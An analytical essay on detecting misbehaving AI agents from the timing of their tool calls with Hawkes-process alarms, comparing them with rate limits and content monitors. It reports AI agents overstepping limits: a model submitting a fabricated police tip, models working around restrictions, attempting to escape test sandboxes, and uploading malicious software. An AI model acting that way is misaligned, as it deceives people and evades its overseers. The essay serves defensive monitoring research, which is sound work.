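Suppose an alarm monitors an agent whose tool calls normally follow a Hawkes process with a baseline of 0.5 calls per minute and an exponential kernel. Each call raises the intensity by 0.8 calls per minute, and this increase decays at a rate of 2 per minute, so the branching ratio is 0.4.

1. Fit the baseline and the kernel to logs from a period without known incidents. Any incident that nobody noticed becomes part of "normal".
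2. Update the intensity after each call with the usual running total.
3. Score each gap between calls. If τ is the rescaled gap from the time-rescaling test, then 1 − e^(−τ) is the probability of a gap at least this short.
4. Accumulate the evidence over many gaps.
5. Pause the agent or alert a person when the total passes a threshold.

Step 4 is necessary because each call in a burst raises the Hawkes model's intensity, which makes the next call less surprising. Suppose the agent gets stuck and makes a call every three seconds. Under a Poisson model with the agent's normal average rate, every gap would score about 0.04. Under the Hawkes model, the score starts at 0.06 and climbs to about 0.35, so no single gap looks unusual any more. But the agent makes 20 calls in a minute when the model predicts only 8.5, and an excess that large has a probability of about 0.05 percent.

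### False alarms from ordinary bursts

The simplest alarm counts the calls in a fixed window. The agent averages 0.5/(1 − 0.4) = 0.83 calls per minute, or about 83 in 100 minutes. If the calls were a Poisson process, the standard deviation of that count would be √83, or about 9.1. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean would then be 111 calls, and the chance of passing it would be 0.14 percent under a normal approximation.

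By the variance formula for Hawkes counts, the real standard deviation is 1/(1 − 0.4) times as large, about 15.2. The threshold of 111 is therefore only 1.8 real standard deviations above the mean, and about 3.6 percent of normal windows pass it. (The true figure is somewhat higher, because Hawkes counts are skewed towards large values.)

A day contains 14.4 such windows. An agent that runs around the clock would set off a false alarm every two days, though the operator had planned for one every 51 days. With 1,000 agents, that is about 520 false alarms a day instead of 19.

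A threshold of k Poisson standard deviations equals only k(1 − n) actual standard deviations, where n is the branching ratio. When n is 0.8, a threshold of three Poisson standard deviations equals 0.6 actual ones, and 27 percent of normal windows would set off the alarm.

Raising the threshold to 129 calls brings the rate back to 0.14 percent. Most alarms could still be false, because incidents are rare. If each agent has one real incident per 1,000 days and the alarm catches them all, the operator of 1,000 agents gets one true alarm a day and 19 false ones.

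The threshold of 129 also depends on an accurate branching ratio. If the average rate is right but the true ratio is 0.5, then 0.6 percent of normal windows exceed the threshold, more than four times the target. If a harmless software update raised the ratio from 0.4 to 0.5 without changing the baseline, the average would rise to 100 calls and about 7 percent of windows would exceed the threshold. The operator would have to refit the model after every such update.

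### More events, stronger triggering or a new link

A count can't show why activity rose. Tripling the example agent's baseline raises its average rate to 2.5 calls per minute, and so does doubling its branching ratio to 0.8. A higher baseline may just mean users are sending more work, while a higher branching ratio could mean the agent keeps reacting to its own failures. A count can also miss a new link between agents, such as agent B starting to respond to messages from agent A, because the total number of events may change little.

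We can test for each change separately with a likelihood ratio. The test compares the normal intensity λ₀ with the intensity λ₁ under an alternative model in which the suspected change has happened. The log of the likelihood ratio, in nats, measures how much better the alternative model predicts the events.

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test keeps a running score S of this evidence. At each event S rises by log(λ₁/λ₀), and between events it falls by the integral of λ₁ − λ₀. Whenever S drops below zero, the program resets it to zero, so that a long normal period can't push S far below zero and delay a later alarm. The alarm goes off when S passes a threshold b.

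The table applies this rule to the example agent, which is B in the new link. Each message from A triggers an average of 0.4 calls by B, with the same timing as before.

| Suspected change | Strongest evidence | Nats added | Nats subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rises from 0.5 to 1.5 per minute | A call after a long silence | 1.10 | 1 per minute |
| Branching ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | A call in the middle of a burst | Up to 0.69 | 0.4 per call |
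| B starts responding to A | A call by B just after a message from A | Up to 0.96 | 0.4 per message |

A call after a long silence is strong evidence of a higher baseline but adds nothing to the score for stronger triggering. Later calls in a burst add more to the triggering score than to the baseline score. After ten calls three seconds apart, for example, another call adds about 0.65 nats to the triggering score and about 0.16 to the baseline score.

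The exact calculation is harder because stronger triggering applies only to events after the change, and the time of the change is unknown. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection for Mutually Exciting Point Processes*, proved that the program only needs to consider change times immediately after an event. It can also discard old events. In their example, discarding events older than twice the kernel's time scale hardly affected the score, but discarding those older than one time scale distorted it enough to risk a false alarm.

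False alarms become rarer roughly exponentially as the threshold b rises, while the delay before a true alarm grows only in proportion to b. Adding 2.3 nats to the threshold makes false alarms about ten times as rare. An operator who runs three tests at once has to raise each threshold by about 1.1 nats to keep the total number of false alarms fixed. Ten event types have 90 possible links between different types, and testing each link separately would add about 4.5 nats to each threshold. This is another reason to rule out links between agents that can't read each other's output.

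CUSUM also requires a specific rival model. The generalised likelihood-ratio test instead estimates the new triggering strengths from recent events and uses the best-fitting values as the rival. That makes it more flexible, but the estimates can fit noise, so it needs a higher threshold.

### Tests on simulated networks

In *Detecting changes in dynamic events over networks* (2016), Li, Xie and colleagues tested the generalised version on simulated streams. They set every method to average one false alarm per 10,000 time units, then measured how long each took to detect a change. One comparison method only counted events, and another tested each network node separately and added up the scores.

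| Change | Counts | Separate nodes | Full Hawkes test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Poisson stream becomes self-exciting | 22.1 | Same as full test | 4.8 |
| Self-excitation in one stream rises from 0.3 to 0.5 | 19.6 | Same as full test | 18.8 |
| All links in a ten-node star strengthen | 8.2 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| Links in the star strengthen while self-excitation almost vanishes | Missed | Missed | 19.8 |
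| All links in a ten-node chain strengthen | 6.1 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| All links in a sparse 100-node network strengthen | Missed | 10.5 | 10.8 |

The fourth row is the best argument for a Hawkes alarm, because only the full test detected the change in the pattern of influence. Li and colleagues say each node's event rate is almost the same before and after this change. But under their settings, the formula for mean rates gives a drop of about a fifth in the total rate, so a count chart set to detect drops as well as rises might also have caught the change.

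The count method seems to have been weak in other rows too. In the top row, the change produces about 180 events in the next ten time units, eight Poisson standard deviations above the usual 100. A good count chart should detect that well before 22 time units. Li and colleagues attribute the failure in the 100-node network to numerical problems when a time bin contains almost no events. The table therefore probably exaggerates the advantage over simple counting.

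Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by tuning the length of the counting window for the best results. At a given rate of false alarms, CUSUM with the correct rival model still detected a change fastest, and the count chart was slowest. CUSUM was also faster than the generalised test when the assumed change was twice or half the true size, or when some of the assumed links were wrong. It failed when the assumed links were unrelated to the real ones.

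In both studies the researchers knew the normal model exactly because they had simulated it, whereas an operator has to estimate it from logs. Wang and colleagues also did not simulate the hidden phases that make agent activity look self-exciting.

Li and colleagues also tried their method on Twitter. They chose 116 events, such as awards and film releases, and for each one collected posts by a connected account and 50 of its followers. Their test separated the periods before and after the events better than the simpler methods did. But they collected the data around known event times, so the results don't show how often the alarm would go off in an ordinary month.

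### Computer networks and a hospital

Such alarms suit network security because intruders can change the timing of connections even when encryption hides the content. Researchers tested scores like those in step 3 on traffic from Imperial College London. They fitted several models to 28 days of connections between 26 computers and one internet server, then scored the following 62 days. For 24 of the computers, the best model let only the most recent connection affect the intensity and didn't assume a shape for the kernel. Self-excitation mattered more than the time of day. For some computers, a model with a daily and weekly pattern predicted worse than one with a constant rate, because their users didn't keep regular hours.

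The researchers had no record of a real attack, so they imitated one by training the model on connections to one server and testing it on connections to another. The mismatch between predicted and actual gaps was larger than for any of the 26 computers in normal use. The result shows that the score responds to a complete change of pattern over two months. The test doesn't measure the rate of false alarms, or whether the score would respond to an intruder who makes only a few connections.

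Brisley (2025), in *Modeling and Applications of Discrete-Time Hawkes Processes*, applied a related model to violent incidents in a secure psychiatric hospital. Staff had rounded the times to about five minutes, so the model predicts the number of incidents in each five-minute interval. It covers twelve wards and separately treats incidents that set off an alarm audible throughout the hospital. On the last four and a half months of data, which contained 174 incidents, it scored 224 nats higher than a Poisson model with a varying baseline. Self-excitation within wards accounted for about 203 of these nats, and alarm-related links between wards for most of the rest.

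The gain is uneven across wards, and part of it reflects a poor baseline. One ward contributed 140 nats. Another 35 nats came from two wards that had no incidents in the test period, where the Poisson model had predicted about 35 incidents in total. For one of these wards it predicted 26 incidents in under five months, although the ward had only 82 in the nine-year record.

The model also forecast 233 incidents when only 174 occurred. Its worst errors were in two wards, where it predicted about twice as many incidents as occurred. One likely reason is that it gave alarms a very long memory, about 66 days for their effect on other wards. Brisley suggests that people may remember an alarm for a long time. But an effect that lasts for months could also come from changes in patients or staff, because the model let each ward's baseline change only once a year, apart from a fixed seasonal and daily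 pattern.

The network and hospital studies show that recent events can improve predictions, which is necessary for a useful alarm but not enough. Neither study set an alarm threshold and counted the incidents it caught.

### A loop that cost $50,000

Operators already have simpler tools against runaway agents. CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Budget Caps* (2026) recommends a cap on calls to each tool, a guard against repeating the same call with the same arguments, a limit on time and steps, and a limit on spending. Each has gaps. For example, the repeat guard doesn't stop an agent that makes ten slightly different searches, and a spending limit lets one agent waste the whole month's budget.

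These tools are meant to catch failures like the one described in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), which attributes the case to a report by the security firm Mandiant. A financial company used an agent to correct errors in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to fix the problem and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. By the time anyone caught it, it had run up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

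A Hawkes alarm could almost certainly have caught this loop. The agent made at least 250 calls a minute, at about $3.30 each. If its normal activity had been like that of the example agent, a CUSUM test for stronger triggering with a threshold of 10 nats would have gone off after 18 calls, or about four seconds. But a plain limit of 20 calls per minute would have stopped the agent a second later, for about $7 more, so the Hawkes model adds almost nothing for a loop this fast.

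A Hawkes alarm is more likely to be useful for slow loops. An agent whose branching ratio has doubled to 0.8 makes 2.5 calls a minute on average and may never reach 20 calls a minute. The two agents that relayed each other's messages for over a week could also have stayed below any reasonable limit, but each quick reply would have added evidence to a test for new links.

A simpler alternative to the Hawkes alarm is to measure the variance of past counts directly and set the threshold from that. For the example agent, this gives the same threshold of 129 calls per 100 minutes without any kernels. Security researchers use the negative binomial distribution in this way because it allows the variance of a count to exceed its mean. When the branching ratio doubles, the agent reaches 129 calls after about 52 minutes on average. A Hawkes alarm would be worth the extra work only if it were clearly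 faster or identified the cause.

### What timing can't show

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police learned of the tip in October, when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

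Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the text of the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited several actions, such as making purchases or creating accounts, but not submitting forms.

In an event stream, this incident is one form submission. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it came unusually early or late, or that it set off further events, so even a well-fitted Hawkes alarm would have had nothing unusual to detect. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the alarm would flag harmless submissions just as often as ones like this. A rule that blocked forms on police websites would have stopped the tip, and a monitor that compared the message with the page might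 have caught it.

Other incidents may leave more of a trace. Anthropic's report, which Fortune quotes, describes most of the behaviours it covers as forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent that tries several ways around a block could produce a cluster of failed calls, or a new link from failed calls to a tool it rarely uses. But a legitimate search for a bug could look the same, so a person or another model would still have to read the log.

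Monitors that read content can also act earlier than a Hawkes alarm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A Hawkes alarm can't flag events as unusual until they have happened, so it can only limit the damage from a series.

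Content monitors can work on a large scale too. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports a search that found four models had reached the open internet during tests. One had uploaded a malicious software package, again a single action. The advantages of monitoring timing are that it takes very few resources and doesn't require access to private text.

That advantage disappears if the events are errors rather than tool calls, because a person or program must read the log and recognise a false claim as an error before a Hawkes model can use it. Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor sees each incident promptly, and they note that detection delays could let incidents accumulate before a human takes over. A Hawkes model of errors would therefore supplement a content monitor, and could help it by indicating when to check more carefully.

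### A fair test

A fair test would measure whether the alarm catches incidents that a simpler tool misses when both produce false alarms at the same rate.

1. Split the tasks by date. Fit the models on the earliest tasks, choose thresholds on later ones, and use the latest only for the final test. Keep all sessions of one task in the same part.
2. Have reviewers label incidents and their starting times from the full logs, without seeing any alarms.
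3. Set every method to the same rate of false alarms, such as one per 100 agent-days.
4. Measure recall, the share of incidents that each method catches at that rate.
5. Measure the delay from the start of an incident to the alarm, in minutes, in calls and in money.
6. Count the incidents that the Hawkes alarm catches and a well-tuned rate limit misses, and the reverse.

An agent-day should mean 24 hours of activity. Coding agents spend most of their session time waiting for users, and counting this time would make any alarm look better than it is.

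The comparison should also include a model of overdispersed counts, a guard against repeated calls, a model with hidden phases and a content monitor. Results should be reported separately for each type of incident, since a high overall recall could come entirely from fast loops that a rate limit would also stop.

The main obstacle to measuring recall is the small number of incidents. Estimating recall to within ten percentage points takes about 100 incidents. If incidents occur once per 1,000 agent-days, that requires about 100,000 agent-days, or 1,000 agents running for more than three months. Researchers could plant incidents to get results sooner, but those results would apply only to the kinds they planted. Checking the false-alarm rate requires less data. At one false alarm per 100 agent-days, 2,500 agent-days would produce about 25, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error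 of 20 percent of its value if the alarms are independent.

No one appears to have published a test of this kind on agent logs. Yan and colleagues did the closest work, but they report gains in held-out log likelihood, not recall, false alarms per agent-day or detection delay. These measures can't be calculated from the gains, because a model can predict slightly better at many ordinary moments and still miss the few incidents that matter. AgentLogs has enough sessions for a first attempt, but someone would have to label many more incidents than the 161 errors in the current sample.
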